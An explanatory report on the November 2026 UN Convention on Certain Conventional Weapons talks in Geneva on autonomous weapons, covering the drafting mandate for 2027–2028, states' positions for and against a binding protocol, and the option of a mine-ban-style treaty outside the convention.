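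There were several plans for the next stage. Seven countries proposed 25 days of negotiation and a draft protocol in 2027, according to Løvold (2026) in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer proposed 30 days over two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. A protocol is an addition to the convention that binds the states that accept it.

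The parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts instead received two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. States will decide only after the drafting whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) quotes a statement from the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided, confirming the drafting mandate and calling it a significant step forward.

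The experts' task has advanced from listing elements to drafting an instrument, so the ministry's description is defensible. The ICRC nevertheless regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and Stop Killer Robots objected that the decision delays a ban on weapons that attack people. Because the instrument's legal form is undecided, states that expect a voluntary framework may accept stricter wording, while those that fear a treaty have reason to weaken any mandatory wording.

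The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued, as it had at the preparatory meeting, that existing humanitarian law covers these weapons and that nobody had given a convincing reason for further restrictions. It also sees military and humanitarian advantages in the weapons. Türkiye had said that the experts' work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The argument from existing law has some force, since distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an autonomous drone as they do to a rifle.

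Supporters of a treaty reply that states apply those duties very differently. Austria told the preparatory meeting that the world needs legal clarity and should avoid "a myriad of national approaches". Panama stressed that human control makes it possible to establish who is responsible when an attack breaks the law. Human Rights Watch (2026) had urged delegations to keep safeguards ensuring that only a person can change a weapon's targets and mission and that people can deactivate it. Such safeguards matter most when armies are under pressure to abandon them, and a government can change its own policy much more easily than a treaty.

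A binding minimum would constrain only the states that joined. Countries that want one could negotiate it outside the convention so that no single state could veto it, as supporters of the ban on anti-personnel mines did in the 1990s. Russia has called that route counterproductive for autonomous weapons. More than 160 states joined the mine ban, and many armies destroyed their stocks as a result, but the United States, Russia and China never joined, and several of Russia's neighbours have recently left.
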